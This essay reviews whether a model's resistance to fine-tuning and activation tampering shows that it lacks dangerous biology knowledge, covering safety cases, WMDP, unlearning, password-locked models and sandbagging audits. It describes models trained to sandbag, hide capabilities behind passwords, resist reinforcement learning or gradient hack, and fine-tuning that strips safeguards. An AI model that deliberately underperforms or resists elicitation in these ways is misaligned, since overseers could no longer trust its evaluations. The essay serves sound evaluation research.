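# Tamper resistance as evidence that a language model lacks a dangerous capability

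## Safety cases, inability arguments and model tampering

Tamper resistance is the extent to which a language model keeps failing at a harmful task after someone has altered its internals to make it succeed. Researchers have proposed it as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that still fails after determined attempts to bring the ability out may not have it. The proposal matters most for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, where a developer would like to show that a model is harmless because it lacks the knowledge, not just because it refuses to answer.

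In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a language model that anyone can download, on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. It answered 65.5% correctly. After further training meant to remove that knowledge, it scored 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score on a broad test of academic subjects fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%. A developer cannot tell from the low biology score whether the capability is absent or suppressed. If it is absent, the model has no working internal machinery for answering the questions and would have to learn the subject. A suppressed capability is still present inside the model but cut off from its output.

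Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained a simple classifier to read the right answer off the retrained model's internal signals, using half the questions for training and half for testing, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for strings of text that would make a larger model, Yi-34B, answer. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the retrained model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. This second test is weak evidence because it used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Li and colleagues also concede that their method does not stop someone who has a copy of the model from training the knowledge back in, and the developer needs to know whether such training revives hidden knowledge or teaches it afresh.

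### The argument a developer has to make

A developer usually makes this kind of claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The practice comes from older industries. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recount how sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once equated safety with following design rules. They say accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts that following rules made developers examine their systems thoroughly. Nuclear power and aviation now use safety cases. The developer has the burden of proof, since reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

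A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary AI model. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers an online service open to anyone with a free account, with a safety margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for further training that uses about a tenth of the original computing budget. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new case. Scope matters most for tampering, because the claim that a model lacks a capability means little unless the developer specifies what people may do to the model.

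Critics object that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and about as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried and nothing stopped it; their example is a system on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that measures around the system, such as monitoring, prevent harm it could otherwise cause. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will reliably behave as intended although it could do harm. A deference argument rests on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

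Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to understand and probably the first that will stop working. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on it first and turn to the others as systems grow stronger, and in biology this shift was visible by 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, collects the developers' own statements. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, and OpenAI chose as a precaution to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Once a model reaches that level, its developer can't assume inability on the grounds that the model is weak. The developer would have to make the model ignorant on purpose and then show that the ignorance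 is real. In Clymer and colleagues' outline, this means, among other things, that the model fails suitable tests even after being trained to pass them.

### What there is to tamper with

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The models that O'Brien and colleagues built have 6.9 billion weights arranged in 32 layers. Training sets the weights, and they don't change in ordinary use. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. In these models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has 4,096 activations between one layer and the next, and their values change with each new text.

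Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a comparatively small set of examples. At each step, the software measures how badly the model predicts a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, the long first run in which the model acquires most of what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which took roughly 15,600 processor-hours on high-end hardware. Their longest fine-tuning attack used about 305 million tokens and 34 processor-hours.

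Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin tables, for example B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. The thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total, under 1% of the original. However, the product BA can only express a restricted set of changes to W, so a tester who tries only LoRA leaves some possible changes untested. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks both with LoRA and by fine-tuning all the weights.

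Model tampering differs from an input attack, in which the attacker changes only the text given to the model. One simple input attack places worked examples before the real question; O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-and-answer pairs. The automated string search that Li and colleagues ran on Yi-34B is also an input attack. It uses the model's internals to find an effective string, but it changes only the input text and leaves the weights as they were.

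A tampering attack changes a model's weights or internal activations to bring out a behaviour. The standard example for weights is fine-tuning on dangerous material. For activations, O'Brien and colleagues added small disturbances at five points between the first layer and the last, and adjusted them over 64 steps to make the model answer a set of 32 practice questions as well as possible. They then tried the same disturbances on other questions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses "tampering" only for changes to weights. The broader definition suits an inability argument better, because that argument depends on whether the knowledge can be brought out by any internal route.

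The distinction between hostile prompts and tampering matters because common safeguards resist the first much better than the second. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Tamirisa and colleagues credit this training with substantial robustness against hostile prompts, but a handful of fine-tuning steps defeats it. A model's refusal of every wording of a question is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't answer. Fine-tuning can remove the refusal and show whether the model has the capability. This motivates the proposal, which O'Brien and colleagues find in six earlier papers, that a model which withstands many different tampering attacks probably lacks the neural circuitry for the harmful behaviour.

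A claim that a model withstands tampering must state how many fine-tuning steps and examples, and how much computing time and expertise, the attacker has. Without such limits the question is trivial, because an attacker who can train a model from scratch can give it any knowledge for which there is data. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the weights in any way but will not use a significant fraction of the computing that went into the original training, since with that much he could train his own model without safeguards. They also point out that a model could pass by having its weights overwritten with noise. That model would be useless, so any tamper-resistance result has to include a measure of what else the model can still do.

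### Who holds the weights

In a closed-weight release, the developer keeps the weights and serves the model itself, typically through a website or a programming interface. The developer can screen the text that outsiders send and receive, and can withdraw or replace the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, so an outsider can sometimes change the weights of a closed model without obtaining them. Li and colleagues count harmful fine-tuning of this kind among the threats their method should address.

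In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download and change. The developer then cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them.

With closed weights, and leaving customer fine-tuning aside, the person who tampers is a tester working for the developer or an auditor, who wants to find out what the model contains. With open weights, testers can tamper for the same reason, but any user can also run the same attack with bad intent. The same experimental result can therefore support a strong claim about a closed-weight model but only a weak one about an open-weight model. Li and colleagues' admission about retraining is much more damaging for a model that anyone can download than for one behind an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning.

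### Two ways to make a model ignorant

Unlearning is further training of a finished model to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest. Li and colleagues' method, CUT, finds the direction that separates the model's activations for the prompt "You are a novice at [subject]" from those for "You are an expert at [subject]". It then pushes the activations for dangerous text in that direction and keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

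Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before the model's first training run. The stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

### WMDP-Bio

Nearly all the experiments on these methods need a way to measure dangerous knowledge without spreading it, and they commonly use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. According to the Center for AI Safety's page *The WMDP Benchmark*, the center convened a consortium with the data company Scale AI, and academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The version that Li and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 has 3,668 questions across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity,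 including 1,273 on biology. It also replaces the unlearning method CUT with one called RMU.

Each question has four options and one correct answer, so guessing earns 25% on average. The software records the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The questions cover topics such as virology, the history of bioweapons and techniques for reconstructing viruses. They come close to information that would be hazardous in itself but do not include it. Safety-case writers call this a proxy task, which is a safe test chosen so that failing it indicates inability at the dangerous task.

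There is some evidence that a low score on the public questions of the WMDP benchmark indicates a lack of more sensitive knowledge too. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. They conclude that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a weapon. An inability argument relies on the low score, which is evidence about the facts a model has memorized but not about its laboratory skill, planning or tool use.

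A score above the 25% expected from guessing also doesn't necessarily show leftover knowledge. The March 2024 version had 1,520 biology questions, so a pure guesser would score within about two percentage points of 25% about 95% of the time. Zephyr's 29.3% is outside that range, but the excess could come from leftover knowledge or from skill at taking tests, which can raise a WMDP-Bio score considerably. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options, without the question.

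O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions of WMDP-Bio. One drops the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly without seeing the question, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the list of options. Instead, the software measures how probable the model finds each answer separately and takes the highest. Their own unfiltered model, whose training data included the dangerous biology, scores 53% on the full test, 43% on the first of these versions and 36% on the second. Because the same model can score so differently, a WMDP-Bio score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

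## The step from failed tampering to a missing capability

A developer who has tried and failed to bring out a capability still has to explain why those failures mean the capability isn't there. The usual explanation is that the model lacks the circuitry, and O'Brien and colleagues give it twice. When reviewing earlier work, they say that robustness to diverse attacks would be "convincing evidence" that the circuitry is missing, and when discussing closed-weight models, they call it "strong evidence." Both times they attribute the argument to others and use it to explain why their own results matter, but don't defend it.

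### Where the claim comes from

Both passages cite the same six works, and at least two of these don't draw the conclusion in their main discussion. Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer could support an inability argument. The evidence they list includes expert judgement, threat modelling, studies of how much a model helps human users, forecasts and capability tests, but not tampering. Further training appears in their example only as a safety margin. They expect that later safety cases may need evidence about how a system works inside, because a system might strategically change its behaviour to pass tests. They add that even developers lacked that understanding in 2024.

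In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether fine-tuning could bring it out without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough. This supports a premise of the claim, because if fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities, its failure to bring one out is evidence that the ability is absent. But they don't go on to conclude that the underlying circuitry is missing, and they warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when testers lack good demonstrations. They also note that in earlier experiments, where fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, it isn't clear whether the fine-tuning brought out a hidden capability or put back one that had been removed.

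*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can easily undo even defences built to resist tampering. It leaves for future work the question of what distinguishes weak from robust suppression inside a model. The other three citations are a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues on how durable the safeguards of open-weight models are, a 2024 survey of harmful fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues, and *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter and colleagues. Elsewhere in their paper, O'Brien and colleagues cite these three, along with Greenblatt's and Che's papers, for the finding that fine-tuning on a few examples efficiently brings out latent capabilities.

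That finding makes failed tampering informative, but a developer needs several more premises to conclude that the model lacks the capability. Writers on safety cases have set out most of them.

### The premises around a tampering result

Clymer and colleagues break an inability argument based on capability tests into five sub-claims. Tampering evidence helps support only some of them.

| Sub-claim | What tampering evidence contributes |
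|---|---|
| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the dangerous strategies either | Nothing: this depends on the choice of tasks |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them | Direct support |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out a model's ability at these tasks | Support only if testers also run the attacks on models that they know are hiding the ability |
| The model will stay incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of use | Support for modifications no stronger than the attacks |
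| The testers are about as good as users and the AI system itself at finding ways to cause harm | Nothing: this depends on the testers' skill and imagination |

The reliability of fine-tuning is the hardest of these to establish. Clymer and colleagues give four reasons why fine-tuning on human demonstrations could leave a capability hidden: the model might be able to do the task by a method other than the one demonstrated, the training might fail for technical reasons, the examples might be too few or too similar, or a sufficiently advanced system might deliberately resist the training. They say that researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning works as a test. Diverse attacks are therefore worth asking for, since one method may succeed where another fails.

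Clymer and colleagues treat fine-tuning on demonstrations as the best available method of attack, and they give less weight to failed attempts with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model's good answers more frequent by rewarding them, so it fails if the model never happens to produce a good answer, even if the model has the ability.

The sub-claim about later modification also covers unintended changes. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a system that keeps learning from its users has hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out weapon-building steps it didn't know before. A tampering test before release could only address this indirectly, by showing how much training the model can absorb without gaining the dangerous capability.

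In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an inability argument for cyberattacks in more detail. They use a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which lays out the case as a tree. Claims are statements about the system that become more specific further down the tree. An argument connects a claim to the ones below it, by splitting the claim into parts or by substituting something similar that testers can measure. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom. A side-claim is an assumption that an argument depends on, and a defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

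The same notation, applied to tampering and biology, gives a tree like this:

- Claim: the model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, because it lacks the knowledge.
  - Argument: substitute a safe test for the dangerous task.
  - Side-claim: a model without the knowledge for the test also lacks the knowledge for the dangerous task.
  - Defeater: the developer wants to release the model and chooses a test on which it does badly.
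  - Claim: the model has no working machinery for answering the test questions.
    - Argument: substitute the model's behaviour after tampering for its internal machinery.
    - Side-claim: the attacks would have brought out the knowledge if the model had it.
    - Side-claim: nothing else kept the score down, such as general damage to the model.
    - Defeaters: an outsider has better training data than the testers; the demonstrations don't suit the model; the training fails for technical reasons; all the attacks share a blind spot.
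    - Claim: after every attack in a stated set, each with a stated budget, the model scores no better than chance.
      - Evidence: the scores after each attack, the model's scores on other subjects, and the results of the same attacks on models with hidden knowledge.

The argument is most likely to fail at the side-claim that the attacks would have worked if the model had the capability. In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues divide the same problem into two possibilities. Testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Fine-tuning is evidence against both. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model could not evade fine-tuning without a sudden and significant jump in ability, which testers could watch for by following the trend across a family of models. They assume, without offering evidence, that insufficient effort and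 sandbagging are the only ways a test can miss a capability.

They also suggest when testers may stop. In the most demanding case, testers keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain, and ideally until no known approach would predictably give a large improvement. An independent reviewer then checks the records. Even then, an attacker might have better data. A state, for example, might own a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would make much better training material than anything the testers have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a somewhat better attack still wouldn't produce a dangerous model. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend a margin of safety, which developers could measure by also testing the model on easier versions of the task, since a model that fails those too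 is further from being dangerous.

A developer could also create a margin by giving testers a larger attack budget than any likely attacker would have. But fine-tuning can give a model new capabilities as well as reveal existing ones.

### Three states of a model

A model that scores near chance on dangerous biology before any attack could be in one of three states. The capability may be suppressed, in which case a fairly short attack should restore it. It may be absent but easy to teach, because the model has the background science and can learn the missing facts from a modest amount of text. Or it may be absent and hard to teach, because the model also lacks much of the background or learns the subject slowly for some other reason.

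If the model still fails after a long attack, the best explanation is that it lacks the capability and would need a lot of training to learn it. The attack would normally have restored a suppressed capability, and it would have taught the model a missing one that takes little training to learn. But the capability could still be suppressed if something blocked its recovery, as later experiments show some safeguards do. It could also be missing but learnable with little training, if the attack stopped before the model had seen enough material.

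If no outsider can train the model, the developer doesn't strictly need to show that it resists tampering. The absence of the capability is then enough for an inability argument, whether the capability would be easy or hard to teach. A model can therefore lack the capability, as the developer claims, and still fail a tampering test because the testers taught it the subject.

A failed tampering test is hard to interpret because the final score doesn't show where the model's knowledge came from. If the score climbs well above chance during the attack, the attack may have recovered suppressed knowledge or taught new knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues face a similar problem with prompts. They say a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, to test whether a model can translate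 French words, the tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not give it a French–English dictionary. Training data can also supply the capability being tested. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran went twice through 24,453 documents on the subject of the test, so any knowledge that a model showed at the end could have come from those documents.

A comparison model can help testers tell whether an attack is recovering hidden knowledge or teaching the subject from scratch. Ideally, it has the same architecture and training as the suspect model, except that it never saw the dangerous material. Testers run the same attack on both models. If both improve at the same rate, the attack is teaching the subject and there is no sign of hidden knowledge. If the suspect model improves much sooner, it probably already had some of the knowledge.

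O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison possible by training filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its biology score, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles had nothing to do with weapons biology, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge already.

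The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is imperfect. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and their list of suspicious terms included words as general as "pathogen", so the filtered models also missed some harmless biology. An unfiltered model might therefore learn faster because it knows more biology, even if it has no hidden knowledge of the tested facts. The comparison also requires a second pretraining run, which few developers are likely to pay for when the model is large.

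### How much a pass should change a developer's mind

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, but suggest that later work could assign probabilities to the claims and propagate them through the tree. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate such a calculation.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models that all score near chance before any attack, 300 have a hidden capability and 700 lack it, so the starting probability that a given model has a hidden capability is 30%. An attack misses a hidden capability 20% of the time. A model passes if it still fails at the harmful task after the attack, and models that lack the capability pass 95% of the time. The other 5% allows for attacks that teach the model something, including how to take the test. This seems to happen in practice. When O'Brien and colleagues altered their filtered models'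 activations, scores rose on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without a list of options, and they suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

After one attack, 60 of the 300 models with a hidden capability pass (300 × 0.2), and so do 665 of the 700 ignorant ones (700 × 0.95). The probability that a passing model is hiding something is therefore

60 / (60 + 665) ≈ 8%.

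Suppose the testers run three attacks and the model passes all three. If the attacks are independent, meaning that when one misses a hidden capability the others are no more likely to miss it, only 2.4 of the 300 models with a hidden capability would pass all three (300 × 0.2³), compared with about 600 of the 700 models without one (700 × 0.95³). The probability that the model has a hidden capability then falls to about 0.4%. If the attacks are fully correlated, every model that passes the first also passes the other two, so the probability stays at 8%, the same as after one attack.

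Real attacks probably lie in between, and even a small shared blind spot matters a great deal. Suppose none of the three attacks can reach 30 of the 300 hidden capabilities, and they miss each of the other 270 independently, at a rate that keeps each attack's overall miss rate at 20%. About 30 models with a hidden capability then pass all three attacks, alongside the 600 models that lack the capability, so a model that passes has about a 5% chance of hiding it. Adding more attacks with the same blind spot could never bring that chance below about 4.8%, because the same 30 models would still pass. Some researchers have measured how correlated real attacks are.

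The starting probability matters just as much. The same attacks lead to very different conclusions for different models:

| Probability of a hidden capability before testing | After one pass | After three independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 65% | 8% |

A developer who filtered the dangerous material out of the training data might reasonably start near the top of this table. A developer who trained on that material and tried to remove the knowledge afterwards should start much lower down, since O'Brien and colleagues conclude that methods applied after pretraining typically fail to remove the underlying circuitry. If that second developer's model withstood one attack, it would still be more likely than not to have a hidden capability. A tampering result therefore has to be interpreted alongside the model's training history, and a good part of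 the confidence in a filtered model comes from that history rather than from the attacks.

A longer attack makes a pass stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability, but it makes a failure weaker evidence that the capability was hidden. With the original attack, 240 models with a hidden capability fail the tampering test and only 35 models without one do, so a failing model probably had a hidden capability (87%). Now suppose a much longer attack uncovers every hidden capability but also teaches the subject to 60% of the models that didn't know it. A pass now rules out a hidden capability, but the failures include 300 models that had one and 420 that didn't. The probability that a failing model had a hidden capability falls to 42%, not much above the 30% before testing. A developer who wants to learn from either result should therefore record the score throughout the attack.

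The 20% miss rate is probably the least certain input here. Testers can estimate it only on models they know have a hidden capability, and these may be easier to unlock than a model that hides one naturally. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because they thought tying test results to a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve.

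### What "circuitry" adds

Testers observe that a model does not perform a task after a particular list of attacks. Concluding that it lacks the circuitry means predicting that untried attacks will also fail, unless they teach the model the subject. Developers need this prediction because nobody can run every possible attack. But O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, and that other tampering attacks would likely extract more unwanted information from their models.

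Saying that a model "lacks the circuitry" for a task adds to the finding that it failed after the attacks only if the phrase means that the model has no internal mechanism for the task. If it just means "fails after the attacks", it restates that finding and doesn't help predict the results of other attacks. To support the stronger claim, researchers need some way to look for the mechanism other than attacking the model and watching its answers.

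One way to test for a capability is to train a classifier on the model's activations, but a near-chance result, like the one Li and colleagues got, may not show that the capability is absent. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations for dangerous text are at right angles to the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as erasing all the linearly encoded information there, which is the kind a simple classifier can read. Yet Wikipedia articles were enough to bring the knowledge back. If the erasure worked as intended, a simple classifier would have found nothing in a model that still had the capability in its weights.

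O'Brien and colleagues cite only one study of mechanism, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), by Jain and colleagues. In the quoted passage, Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a minimal transformation on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", that makes the capabilities seem to have changed. Further fine-tuning on a task that needs a hidden capability revives it with relatively few examples.

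This account of suppression is plausible, and it explains why short attacks so often succeed. It also supports the premise that tampering finds hidden capabilities, at least where later fine-tuning hid them. But it describes the inside of a model that still has the capability. To argue that a model lacks the capability, we would also need a description of the inside of such a model and a way to tell the two kinds of model apart without using attacks.

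Nobody seems to have had a method for finding such circuitry by August 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues wrote that little research had studied the mechanisms behind deep and shallow ignorance. They published their models partly so that others could study these mechanisms, and Che and colleagues had released 64 models with a similar hope. The filtered and circuit-broken models are a promising pair to start with because both do badly on the biology test, but the Wikipedia experiment shows that only the circuit-broken model still holds much of the knowledge. Researchers could therefore check whether a proposed method gives the right result for each model.

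## Whether fine-tuning finds capabilities that a model hides

Researchers test how strongly a failed attack suggests that a capability is absent by training a model to hide a capability they know it has, then attacking it as if they didn't know. If fine-tuning brings out the hidden capability, testers have some reason to trust the same fine-tuning when it brings out no such capability in an unfamiliar model.

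### Password-locked models

To build their test models, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to copy a much weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, it gave good answers. For programming problems, the strong model had 7 billion weights and the weak one, Pythia-1B, had about 1 billion. The score with the password shows how much an attack ought to recover, which testers never know for an ordinary model.

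They then attacked the locked models without the password, mainly by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct answers (demonstrations). On programming and mathematics problems, a single demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a written-out solution and is easier to memorize. WMDP-Bio is also multiple-choice, so a tester who fine-tunes on a few dozen of its questions and sees no improvement may have used too few.

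The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything the model was hiding. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and demonstrations for one subject could unlock another that had a different password. But demonstrations from subjects outside the locked range weren't very effective.

A password-locked model is probably easier to unlock than a model that hides a capability naturally. The locked model was trained to use the hidden skill whenever the password appeared, so the skill may be easier to elicit than one the model rarely uses. The hiding is also simple, because it depends only on whether the password is present.

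Most of these experiments also added the hiding late, by further training a finished model, and such changes may be superficial. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, to apply chains of simple functions to short strings of digits. They locked some models after normal training and trained others in the locked state from the start. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score, though they all eventually unlocked with a small number. But a tester who decides how much fine-tuning to try by practising on models that were locked late could give up too soon on a capability that a model has hidden since pretraining.

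### Tests on harder models

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues tried to elicit hidden capabilities from ordinary password-locked models and from a harder kind that combines the password with circuit breaking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning, and that methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best. On code generation, fine-tuning worked on the harder kind but prompting did not, according to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

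Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested both kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, using versions built on Mistral language models, and got a less clear result. The table shows the accuracy they measured under each attack, in percent. In a prefilled answer, the tester writes the opening words for the model. Before their capabilities were hidden, the base models had only general pretraining, while the instruct models had also learned to follow instructions.

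| Model | Prefilled answer | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57 | 58 | 39 | 28 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 50 | 51 | 21 | 18 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61 | 27 | 55 | 58 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 25 | 28 | 34 | 29 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt recovered far more of the hidden capability than fine-tuning did, so a tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have badly underestimated it. On the circuit-broken base model, however, fine-tuning all the weights scored more than 30 points higher than the five examples.

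These results show that a standard fine-tuning recipe can fail on a model of the type that fine-tuning supposedly unlocks easily, but they don't overturn Greenblatt and colleagues' finding. Niyigaba and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline for their own new method, which adjusts a small set of internal components. They chose each method's settings using 400 MMLU questions, and a determined tester might have searched harder for fine-tuning settings that worked.

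Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested much larger models in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, including two with 70 billion weights that it had trained to underperform on some tests. The other team tried to identify which models were underperforming, using prompts, transcripts and classifiers trained on the models' activations, but judged only one of the five correctly.

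The rules then allowed training. The testers fine-tuned repeatedly on a single correct demonstration of a test, written by a stronger model. This brought out everything that one of the two sandbagging models was hiding. They ran out of time to try it on the other model's hidden skill, but it worked there too after the game. Two successes are encouraging but don't establish a low miss rate, since even a method that misses half of all hidden capabilities would succeed both times in a quarter of cases.

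Even when allowed to train the models, the testers judged only two of the five correctly, partly because fine-tuning also improved honest models. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Such gains make it hard to prove that a model was sandbagging, but they matter less for an inability argument, where the developer mainly wants to know how high the score can go.

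### Why a failure of reinforcement learning is weaker evidence

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried several reinforcement-learning methods on their locked models. The methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs, but did worse in mathematics. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model that imitated it produced too few correct solutions to reward. When the researchers trained models to give random output by default, reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. In each case the model still had the capability, but a tester who saw no improvement could easily have concluded that it didn't.

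Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning on correct examples still restored their performance quickly.

Reinforcement learning is still worth trying because a success is informative even if a failure isn't. Taylor and colleagues point out that for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write good example answers, and reinforcement learning may be the only practical option if testers can judge the results. An argument that a model can't do such work would then have to rest on a failure of reinforcement learning, which is weaker evidence than a failure of training on example answers.

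### How supervised fine-tuning can miss a capability

Clymer and colleagues give four reasons why supervised fine-tuning might fail. The one about strategy seems to have affected experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, who asked locked models to explain why a piece of code was wrong. Fine-tuning the models on reference explanations never raised their score to the one they got with the password, probably because they couldn't imitate those explanations well. Fine-tuning on the strong model's explanations brought them very close to it.

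Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations also leaves performance hidden. After training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than it but often stayed far below their real ability, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of its Claude 3 model, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. WMDP-Bio largely avoids the problem because each question has one correct letter, whatever reasoning leads to it. A test of laboratory planning would still have the problem, since the model's best plan might be better than anything the testers could write.

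The second reason is that the training can go wrong. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the password-locked base model, its scores averaged 28%, with a spread of about 17 points across five runs, so a single run could have been very misleading. Fine-tuning can also damage the ability that testers are looking for. Finke and colleagues took an ordinary model that was not concealing any ability and trained it for 64 steps on a weaker model's answers to everyday requests. The share of difficult software flaws that it identified fell from 71% to 32%. Testers can guard against both problems by repeating the attack, keeping the best result, and applying the same training to a model that they know has the capability.

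Clymer and colleagues also warn that the examples may be too few or too similar. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, so a smaller set might not have revealed the hidden capability. Examples from the wrong subject can also fail to reveal one, as Taylor and colleagues found with two sandbagging models. One model underperformed on many tests, and training on a demonstration from one test usually improved its scores on the others. The other model underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles, and training on other tests did not improve its score on them.

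Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either, although Hofstätter and colleagues had found that it could. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test. Fine-tuning a model on general science, or just removing its refusals, could therefore miss knowledge of dangerous biology that fine-tuning on the tested subject would bring out.

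### Whether a model could resist fine-tuning

The last of the four reasons is that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training on purpose. It would choose its outputs so that the resulting changes to its weights left the capability hidden, which researchers call gradient hacking. There is no convincing evidence that models do this, but successful resistance would look just like inability. The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that resisting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in this way would be hard for current models. A commenter on the post explains that a recent safety case used SFT to put an upper limit on how well a model recognizes its own output, but lacked an argument to rule out gradient hacking.

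The post compares a model that tries to resist fine-tuning with developers who try to make models resist it. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that a safeguard survives them. Developers who use TAR control the data, the training procedure and every weight, yet further fine-tuning consistently removes the protection within several hundred steps. The model could influence only its own outputs and activations, which developers can influence too. If developers with more options can't find weights that resist fine-tuning for long, a model of roughly human intelligence should also find it hard.

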